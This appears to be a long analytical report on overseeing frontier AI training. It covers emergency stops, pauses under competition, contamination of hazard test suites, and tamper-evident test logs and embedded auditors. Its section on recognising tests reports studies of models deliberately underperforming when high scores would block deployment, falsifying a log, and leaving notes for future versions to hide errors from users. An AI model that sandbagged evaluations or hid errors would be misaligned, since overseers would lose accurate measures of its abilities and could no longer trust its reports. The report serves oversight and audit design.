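Urgent alerts go straight to the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In September, a run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The automatic stop had failed, and the staff were unsure whether to use their authority to stop the run.

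OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November, describes the central system behind the 35-second stop, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room denies the job any further output. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission to continue. Because the stop no longer depends on code that individual researchers write and change, a repeat of September's failure is less likely.

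Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. But Control Room works by cutting off a model's output, and pretraining doesn't require the model to generate any. If a suite found a dangerous skill in a pretraining checkpoint, Control Room could stop further tests on it, but OpenAI would presumably need another way to stop the training.

Nobody outside the companies appears to have had the power to order any of these pauses. According to Transformer, state laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but set no minimum standard. Even if a developer reported an alarming internal model to California, the governor could not force the company to act. Transformer treats OpenAI's decision to withdraw the long-horizon model as an example of voluntary oversight, and notes that the company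 disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

This dependence on the companies worries some security specialists. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the developers had already been warning others more than a year earlier that safeguards were needed, but did not put them in place themselves. US lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let regulators block internal training as well as commercial releases if they judged the risk unacceptable.

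### Delay and competition

OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of its new security standards or the delays they caused. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. At the price assumed earlier for 50,000 idle chips, an 11-day stop would cost about $26 million. This estimate is rough because OpenAI used the time to test its defences, which also takes computing power.

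The lost time may matter more than the idle hardware. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called the delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

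Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies slowed down later in 2026 despite competition, but neither policy guarantees a pause when a rival is close behind.

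OpenAI has since argued for shared rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman defend commercial competition as a source of progress and choice. InfoCom reports that OpenAI presents its pause as costly because the company did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind less cautious rivals. This is a sensible argument for binding rules, though such rules would also benefit OpenAI by imposing the same costs on its rivals.

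ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, under Attorney General Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The pauses are some evidence against these allegations, but most came after the harm had started.

Managers face much less pressure from an unfinished checkpoint's score than from a public incident. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, whereas only the developer would know that an internal model had passed an alert threshold. OpenAI did disclose its preliminary finding about Astra within a day, but it was already under close scrutiny, having announced the Hugging Face incident less than three weeks earlier.

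## Studies of contamination and optimisation pressure on reused tests

If managers are going to pause training because of a score, the score has to mean the same thing on the thousandth checkpoint as on the first. A test suite loses meaning when its items or scores influence later training, or when the model learns to recognize the tests. Running the suite does not cause this by itself, because testing a checkpoint leaves its weights unchanged.

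| What happens | Effect on a hazard score |
|---|---|
| Test items enter the training data | Raises it, because the model can recall answers |
| Developers choose data or checkpoints by the scores | Lowers it if they prefer low hazard scores, raises it if they report the highest |
| Training rewards resemble the tests | Raises it if training rewards solving such tasks, lowers it if training rewards refusing them |
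| The model recognizes the test | Lowers it if the model expects a high score to bring restrictions, may raise it if the model expects a reward for success |

Most of the published evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks, where developers want high scores. A high hazard score can delay a release, so a developer may be tempted to aim for a low one. The evidence is therefore a better guide to how large these effects can be than to whether they will raise or lower scores on a hazard suite.

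### Leaked answers and broken tasks

A benchmark is contaminated when test items or their answers enter the training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the tasks come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human-written repair or exact details of the problem. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this from the task's identification number alone.

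OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, so if the model solved all of them because of leaked information, contamination raised its score by about 6 points. Contamination may also have helped on easier tasks, so the total effect could be larger.

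Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share c of a hazard suite and can solve a share s of the remaining tasks. Its score is

score = c + (1 − c)s.

If the model's true success rate is 30 percent and it has memorized a fifth of the answers, it scores 44 percent, which is above the alert threshold of 39 in the earlier example. Contamination also makes the suite less sensitive, since a true gain of 10 points appears as 8. Public capture-the-flag challenges are particularly prone to contamination because people often post their solutions online.

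The same audit found faults that lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The tests or descriptions had serious faults in 82 of these tasks, which is 59.4 percent of those examined and 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never gave, and others checked for features it didn't mention. OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate among the other tasks is probably much lower. A model that could do 60 percent of the work would score about 50 percent if it failed every broken task.

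In a dangerous capability suite, broken tasks are worse than leaked ones because they hide ability. They are also easy to overlook, because a failed hacking test looks reassuring and developers are less likely to check it than a failed coding test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Frontier models had improved from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on the public tasks in eight months. If 30 percent are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of this, since human reviewers found that incomplete work could pass on 9.4 percent of the tasks. The audit looked for faulty tasks, not leaked answers, so it can't show how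 much contamination contributed. In its February post, OpenAI had reported some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but it was less frequent and less severe than in SWE-bench Verified.

The research institute Epoch AI reached a similar view of the older benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

### Choosing by score

A developer can distort a score without any leak, simply by choosing the checkpoint with the best result. As in the earlier example of six Claude snapshots, noise inflates the highest score. If n checkpoints are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error σ, the highest score is expected to be too high by

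excess = m_n × σ,

where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal values. For 100 checkpoints, m_n is about 2.5. With a standard error of 5 points, the highest score is therefore expected to be 12.5 points too high.

| Equally good checkpoints | Expected error with 100 tasks (σ = 5 points) | Expected error with 10,000 tasks (σ = 0.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 0.8 points |
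| 100 | 12.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 1.6 points |

The lowest score is too low by the same amount, which matters if a developer has many similar candidates and releases the one with the lowest hazard score. If all 100 candidates have a true score of 45, the lowest measured score is expected to be 32.5, which is below an alert threshold of 39. The developer can therefore release a model whose true score should have triggered an alert, even if everyone involved is honest.

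The error is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same questions. In the earlier 100-task example of sampling error, repeated runs of one checkpoint vary by 3 points with one attempt per task, and by 0.75 points with 16. If the checkpoints are equally able on every task, the lowest score of 100 checkpoints would be about 7.5 points below their average with one attempt per task, or 1.9 points below with 16. Real checkpoints also differ in which tasks they can do, so the error would probably lie between these figures and 12.5 points. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions removes the error, because the error affects only the score the developer used to choose the checkpoint.

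In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers and the votes determine each model's rating. Some companies could test several private versions and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

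LMArena, which runs the site, disputes how much this matters. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two ratings have overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but picking the higher rating turns that noise into an advantage. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 10.6 points, so the better of two identical copies would on average be rated 6 points too high. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which the same formula gives for a standard error of about 5.

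LMArena also notes that the gain disappears as new people vote on the released model. This is a strong defence of Chatbot Arena, but it doesn't apply to a fixed hazard suite, which gets no new data unless someone writes more tasks.

### Kaggle and the case against worrying

The best evidence that reusing test data does little harm comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, and the organizers use the other part only at the end. If contestants had overfitted, meaning they had adapted their models to quirks of the visible part, their scores would drop on the hidden part.

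*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point. By contrast, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2014) had cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting.

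Newer studies of smaller decisions reach similar conclusions. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and deliberately used the test data to pick the best of 30 combinations of settings for each model design. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of designs barely changed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that choosing by validation score did no harm in about 60 percent of tuning runs.

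These findings should be taken seriously, but they transfer poorly to a hazard suite. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, but a suite of agent tasks may have only 100. As the table above shows, that difference alone makes the selection error ten times larger. Several of the competitions with unusually large gaps between the two parts had very small test sets, including one with only 90 examples in the visible part. Kaggle contestants also trained on separate data, so the results don't address contamination. Stable rankings offer little reassurance because an alert threshold applies to a checkpoint's score, not its rank.

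In theory, repeated use can do much more damage. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a worst case in which someone sees the score of each model before designing the next. After k models on a test with N items, that person can inflate the score by an amount on the order of

√(k/N).

Ignoring constants, 100 models could inflate the score on a 10,000-item test by about 10 points, and a 100-item test would offer no real protection. Such inflation requires a deliberate attack, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that something seems to prevent it in practice. But a program that automatically adjusted the training data after each hazard score could run a weaker version of the same search without anyone intending it.

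### Goodhart's law and training rewards

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Singh and colleagues quote the common short version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A capture-the-flag score may track hacking skill well while nobody trains models on such challenges. Once reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving them, the model can also learn their conventions, such as where designers usually hide the flag. Its score then rises faster than its ability to attack a real network.

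Singh and colleagues measured a similar effect by fine-tuning models on data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70 percent, with the total amount of training fixed, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items graded by a model, so the result doesn't apply to its live site. These features make the experiment more relevant to hazard suites, which are also fixed and often rely on model graders.

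Part of a gain like this may be real. A model that has practised thousands of hacking challenges has probably become better at hacking, so a developer shouldn't dismiss the rise as an artefact. If the model's score also rises on a small set of tasks written by different people in a different format, the skill is more likely to be general.

Optimisation pressure can also lower a hazard score. Suppose the safety team trains the model to refuse questions about a list of dangerous laboratory techniques, and the test authors worked from the same list. The score falls sharply, but the model may still answer questions about techniques that aren't on the list. Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of the effect of refusals. It doesn't help if the developer used the list to filter the training data, because the model would then lack knowledge of the subjects in the test, but perhaps not of related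 ones.

### Recognizing the test

Evaluation awareness was already growing during the training of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied checkpoints from an experimental part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. This training included no alignment tests, so the model had not simply learned to recognize familiar items.

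The figure stayed at zero throughout on capability tests. This is mildly reassuring for a hazard suite, but the figure only counts reasoning about being in an alignment test, so the model could still have known that it was taking a capability test. Metagaming, the broader kind of reasoning that OpenAI also tracked in Astra, increased on both capability and alignment tests.

One of the experiments closely resembles a dangerous capability evaluation. The model answered questions after learning that a score above a certain level would block its deployment. Over training, it reasoned more and more about being evaluated, but this increase did not occur in a second version, where a score below that level would block deployment. The stakes therefore seem to matter more than the questions. In the first version, the model deliberately underperformed in 1.7 percent of samples at the end of the experimental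 training and in 10.8 percent by the time OpenAI released o3. Such underperformance would lower a hazard score.

Counting such statements at each checkpoint gives only a partial record of awareness. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of samples at the end of the experimental training to 2.7 percent in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing down such reasoning.

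They also warn that turning every observed failure into a new test and then improving the model against it could select for models that misbehave only when detection seems unlikely. OpenAI's practice of adding tests after incidents is still sensible, but the tests would be more informative if some never influenced training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same o3 checkpoint on invented documents, one set describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and the other a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a programming task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise.

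| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. The same suite could therefore measure mostly ability early in a run, but later also partly measure the model's guess about what the testers want. That guess could raise or lower a hazard score. In ordinary training, correct answers earn rewards, so a late checkpoint might try harder on a hazard test. But companies publish policies under which high hazard scores lead to restrictions, and training data may include those policies. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs with documents alone, so published policies could plausibly do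 the same. However, they tested propensities rather than capabilities, and nobody appears to have shown this effect on a hazard score.

A developer could adapt their method to find out. It would fine-tune one copy of a checkpoint to believe testers reward high hazard scores and another to believe they reward low ones, then run the suite on both. A large gap would mean the raw score was unreliable, and the higher of the two scores would be safer to use. This requires two rounds of fine-tuning and two runs of the suite, which is probably feasible for a few checkpoints in each phase of training. The method may fail on newer models, since Højmark and colleagues found that models can game the measurement when they recognize it as a test.

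### Private items

The most direct protection against contamination is to write new tasks and keep them private. OpenAI recommends this but admits it is resource-intensive. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, three experts checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks, about 5,100 reviews in total, and serious faults still got through. A hazard suite of 100 tasks with six reviews each would need 600 reviews from specialists who are harder to find than programmers.

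Private tasks also need secure storage, as the July 2026 attack on a database containing test answers showed. The developer also has to keep transcripts of its own tests out of later training data, which is easy to forget when successful agent attempts are useful for training.

Easier measures help with tasks that have to be public. A test author can protect the files with a password or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training data. Adding a canary string takes almost no effort, but the string only works if developers filter for it, and the filter misses paraphrased copies.

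### Rotation and generated variants

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets, retiring the old one after each round and reusing it for validation, which guides everyday decisions about the model. For checkpoint testing, a developer could run one set on every checkpoint and save a second for confirming alerts. In a run with 1,000 checkpoints and ten alerts, the second set would be used ten times instead of 1,000.

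Rotating test sets requires more tasks and breaks the continuity of the score. The developer can make the old and new scores comparable by running both sets on some checkpoints. If the agent suite takes 7 percent of the training run's compute, doing this for 50 of 1,000 checkpoints would add about 0.35 percent. Fresh sets also tend to be small. OpenAI's second exploit test for Astra used 20 recent flaws, and a score near 50 percent on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

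A program can produce variants with less work by changing the addresses, passwords and layout of a simulated network each time. Memorized answers then fail, but a model that has learned the general template keeps its advantage. The variants may differ in difficulty, which adds noise, and some may be impossible to solve. For hacking tasks, a script can check that each variant is solvable by running a known solution on it. Biology questions take more work to vary because changing one reagent can change the correct answer, so an expert has to check each new version.

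### Releasing less of the score

Dwork and colleagues developed a reusable holdout, a way to answer many questions about one test set without letting users adapt to it. It works mainly by adding random noise to the results, so that users learn less about individual items. A related approach limits how much feedback users get. Both have better mathematical guarantees than the method that is still standard.

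In the earlier example of 100 equally good checkpoints, each score has a standard error of 5 points from the test. If the developer adds independent noise of the same size, the combined standard error is 7.1 points, and the lowest released score is expected to be 17.7 points too low, compared with 12.5 without added noise. But half of that error comes from the added noise, and the chosen checkpoint's original score is expected to be only about 8.9 points too low. Noise therefore reduces how far a choice can exploit the test items, but makes the score less precise for everyone who sees it.

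A hazard suite can avoid this trade-off if the people who train the model see only whether a checkpoint has triggered an alert, and never the score. The system would still compare the exact score with the threshold, so the alarm would lose no precision. However, the training team could no longer use the scores to spot a fault in its data or a sudden change in learning.

### Separating testers from trainers

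Withholding scores works only if the people who can see them don't also choose the data and checkpoints. Kaggle has this separation, since contestants don't see their results on the hidden part of the test until the competition ends. A developer could copy it by randomly splitting its suite into two halves and running both on every checkpoint. The training team would see the scores for one half, and a separate testing team would see both. If the model scored much lower on hazard questions in the visible half than in the hidden half, the testing team would have evidence that a person or an automated process had adapted the model to the visible items.

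With 100 tasks, each half would have a standard error of about 7 points, so only a gap of roughly 20 points would be convincing for a single checkpoint. Multiple-choice suites are better suited to this check because, with 1,000 questions in each half, a gap of about 4.5 points would be enough.

A separate testing team needs its own staff and computing budget, and it will sometimes misread a score because it doesn't know that the training team changed something the day before. A small developer may not have enough specialists for two teams. Separating the teams also doesn't remove test answers already in public training data or prevent a model from recognizing the tests. To address recognition, a developer could set blocking thresholds on evaluation awareness, as OpenAI's September guidelines propose, but it would have to stop work whenever it could no longer trust the tests, even if no hazard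 score had risen.

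## Test logs as evidence for regulators and auditors

A regulator who wants to rely on checkpoint scores needs to know that nobody changed the record afterwards, that the developer tested the checkpoint it named, and that the test could have found the hazard. Cryptography largely solves the problem of later changes, and special hardware or repeat tests can check which model ran. Experts still have to judge whether the test could have found the hazard.

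### What to record

A log entry should let another person repeat the test and understand what the developer did about the result. The entry below is invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Training step 412,000, with a hash of the weights |
| Suite | Version 3.2, with a hash of the tasks and grading code |
| Prompts and tools | Full instructions, list of tools, copy of the sandbox software |
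| Sampling settings | 16 attempts per task, up to 500,000 tokens each, random seeds |
| Transcripts | 1,600 files, including the model's reasoning |
| Scores | 31 percent overall, with the result of every attempt |
| Failures | 12 sandbox crashes, 140 attempts that ran out of tokens |
| Alert | None (threshold 39 percent) |
| Decision | Continue training, with the time and the name of the person responsible |

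A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single weight in a checkpoint file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Transcripts take up the most space in the logs, but they are small compared with the model's weights. At about four bytes per token, the 800 million tokens in the agent suite described earlier come to 3.2 gigabytes per checkpoint. Transcripts for 1,000 checkpoints would take up about 1.6 times as much space as the weights of a single trillion-parameter checkpoint. Saving space is therefore a poor reason to keep only the scores, especially since nobody can regrade a test without its transcripts.

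The script should create the log entry before the test starts. If it writes an entry only when a test finishes, the log will have no record of a test that someone cancels halfway through.

### What an auditor could learn from the whole series

In this invented log, the alert threshold is 39 percent and the developer releases the last checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Score | Attempts that ran out of tokens | Note |
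|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | 33% | 4% | |
| 640 | 38% | 9% | |
| 650 | None | | Sandbox failure, test not repeated |
| 660 | 44% | 12% | Alert. Retest gave 36%, no full assessment |
| 700 | 35% | 31% | New suite version with a lower token limit |
| 720 | 36% | 33% | Released |

An auditor who sees only the final score of 36 percent has no reason to object. With the whole series, the auditor can see that the model passed the threshold at checkpoint 660, and that the developer let a lower retest cancel the alert even though the two scores average 40 percent. The developer then cut the token limit, and a third of the later attempts ran out of tokens. The developer may have had an innocent reason for the cut, such as a smaller computing budget, but the final score is not comparable with the earlier ones. The auditor could ask the developer to test checkpoint 720 again with the old limit.

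Records from training can also show behaviour that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors from users. Both examples concern propensity, but a log of capability scores would likewise show a skill that appeared months before release.

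Test logs can be too long for auditors to read in full. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A suite with 1,600 attempts on each of 1,000 checkpoints produces 1.6 million transcripts, and an auditor could read only a small sample. The fields for failures and settings are therefore very important, because a simple program can search them for anything unusual.

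### Detecting changes to the record

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i),

where H is the hash function. If someone lowers the score at checkpoint 660, the hash for that entry changes, and so does every hash after it.

The developer could still recalculate the whole chain after making the change. To prevent this, it has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. The hash is 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the results. If a regulator receives one every Friday, the developer can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the most recent Friday.

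Write-once storage adds protection against deletion, because files in it can't be changed or erased until a set date. A hash chain shows that a missing entry once existed but can't restore it. People who don't train the model should control the storage, and AI agents that do research work should not be able to reach it, because they might alter the results.

Neither technique can detect an entry that was false when the developer wrote it, or a test that never entered the log.

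### Proving which checkpoint ran

The model that an outsider tests is often not quite the one the developer releases. Apollo Research's summary of its own work, *Scheming research*, describes the GPT-5.3-Codex checkpoint that Apollo assessed as near-final and representative of the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a more serious case. After six hours of expert red-teaming, the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method of getting around its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

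Publishing a hash of the released weights would show whether they match the weights recorded in the log. A developer could still record one checkpoint's hash and test a weaker checkpoint, so a match would not show that the released weights produced the logged answers.

Trusted hardware is one way to link a test result to the model that produced it. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. The processor hashes the program and weights loaded into this area and runs the test. It then uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement of what it ran, and an auditor checks the signature. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks this way, so that auditors and users can verify a result while the developer's model and other sensitive data stay private.

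*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the method depends on the hardware makers. An auditor has to trust that the manufacturer protected its keys and that nobody has found a way into the sealed area. Researchers have broken such protections before, for example with BadRAM, which exploits how the processor addresses its memory. Agent tests are also harder to seal than multiple-choice questions because the model's tools and target machines usually run elsewhere. If the signed statement doesn't cover them, the developer could make a hacking task impossible by changing the target.

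A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash, and then produces a proof that a model with exactly those weights gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights, but producing it takes far more computation than producing the answer. The agent suite accounts for 1.8 percent of the training run's operations, so if a proof took 1,000 times as much computation as the answer, proving every answer in the suite would take 18 times as much as the run itself.

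Proving a random sample is more realistic. One attempt in 10,000 gives 160 attempts over the whole run and, on the same assumption, takes about 0.2 percent of the run's computation. If the developer falsified a share f of the attempts, the chance that a sample of m includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

If 2 percent of the logged attempts are falsified and an auditor checks 160 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one falsified attempt is about 96 percent. The auditor has to choose the sample after the developer has committed to the log, because otherwise the developer could falsify only the attempts that nobody will check.

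Rerunning the tests is the simplest method. The auditor loads a saved checkpoint, compares its hash with the log and repeats the suite. Rounding differences between chips can change a token and everything after it, so the new transcripts won't match the old ones exactly, but the score should be close. In the earlier example of 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks, the difference between two runs of the same checkpoint has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a difference of 4 points would be suspicious.

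The auditor can also feed a logged transcript to the checkpoint and calculate the probability it assigns to each token. If a noticeably different model wrote the transcript, many of the probabilities will be too low. This check is much faster than generating a new attempt because the chips can process the whole text at once.

If running the full suite on 1,000 checkpoints takes 7 percent of the training run's resources, an auditor could repeat it on ten of them using 0.07 percent. But if the developer had falsified the results for 50 of the 1,000, ten checkpoints chosen at random would include one of those 50 only about 40 percent of the time. The auditor would need to test about 45 checkpoints to have a 90 percent chance of including one. Reruns also require the developer to keep its checkpoints, and the auditor needs secure access to the weights and a well-isolated place to run hacking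 tests.

### Weak tests and missing runs

A developer could pass all of these checks with a useless test. Suppose it tests every checkpoint on AISI's long network intrusion task with the 500,000-token limit, which was far too low for that task. The log would be genuine, the hardware would confirm which checkpoint was tested, and a rerun would give the same score of zero.

The log does help an expert notice weak elicitation. Many refusals, tool errors or attempts that ran out of tokens suggest that the score is too low. An auditor could also compare the hazard suite with the developer's commercial benchmarks. If the company gives its model good tools and repeated attempts when it measures programming for a product launch, but a single attempt with basic tools when it measures hacking, it probably hasn't made its best effort to measure hacking. The strongest check is for the auditor to try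 to get higher scores from a few checkpoints.

Sometimes an auditor should conclude that the evidence is too weak to support a verdict. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoint it examined. An audit that must end in a pass or a fail would hide this uncertainty.

Logs can also omit runs. A developer could test a checkpoint privately and log the test only if it liked the result, or train a branch of the model that never appears in the log. If checkpoints are numbered, an auditor can see when one is missing. To look for unlogged branches, the auditor could compare the log with records of how the company used its chips. A cluster of 50,000 chips provides 120 million chip-hours over 100 days. If training and logged tests account for 110 million and nobody can explain the other 10 million, the auditor could investigate whether they were used for an unlogged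 branch.

This kind of accounting catches large omissions but not small ones. Tuning a checkpoint on 6.3 billion tokens takes about 0.04 percent of the computation in a 15-trillion-token run, too little to distinguish from ordinary errors. An employee who knows that the tuning took place may be a better source. *Certified Safe* recommends research on tracking computing use and stronger protection for whistleblowers, partly because a firm could avoid the paper's approval scheme by using an unapproved model internally.

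### Disclosure and audit law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, document adversarial testing and keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results. Developers who sign the Code of Practice also give the AI Office a model report that explains their risk assessment. According to the excerpts in METR's comparison, the Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A series of checkpoint scores would be useful evidence that a model was still below that tier, but these provisions don't require a score from every checkpoint.

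California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The passage METR quotes leaves the choice and timing of tests to the developer. Like the disclosure duties in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, this duty to describe a process does not by itself produce a training log.

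The duty to comply under SB 53 could matter more. If a developer promised in its published framework to test every checkpoint, the law would require it to do so, and the log would be the obvious evidence that it had. But this duty also gives a cautious legal department a reason to want fewer promises in the framework.

Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that the Frontier Act, a proposed federal law, would require larger developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year and publish quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The very largest developers would be subject to an additional independent auditing regime. An annual audit might take place months after a training run ended, so the auditor would rely heavily on records made during the run.

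### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Altman pledged that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. That month *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, recommended that such arrangements include continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for raising concerns. The first agreements, which OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower.

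| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' control, and whether monitors would notice | Selected checkpoints, training code and data, records of reinforcement learning |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from relevant checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | A handful of models, raw reasoning, past transcripts, safety cases |
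| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

None of the four is checking dangerous capability scores across a run, but the evidence Apollo and METR will see is close to what an auditor of a checkpoint log would need. UA.News reports that Apollo's access includes the reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning, and that its staff can query intermediate checkpoints. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, METR can decide what to investigate within the run OpenAI selected. This is much more access than the week METR had with one earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5.

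Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, and the pilot follows this design. One of the four claims it tests is that training did not incentivize subversion. A similar claim about capability might be that no checkpoint before day 65 could have completed a certain intrusion. An evaluator could test this claim on the saved weights.

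The agreements limit what the public will learn. Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

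According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also cannot publish results from its six-week pilot about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public findings will cover released models. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report. Transluce is not taking payment, and it will disclose which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, so readers can tell whether a lack of reported problems reflects a lack of access.

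Much of the criticism concerns the September pledge. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from its promise. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

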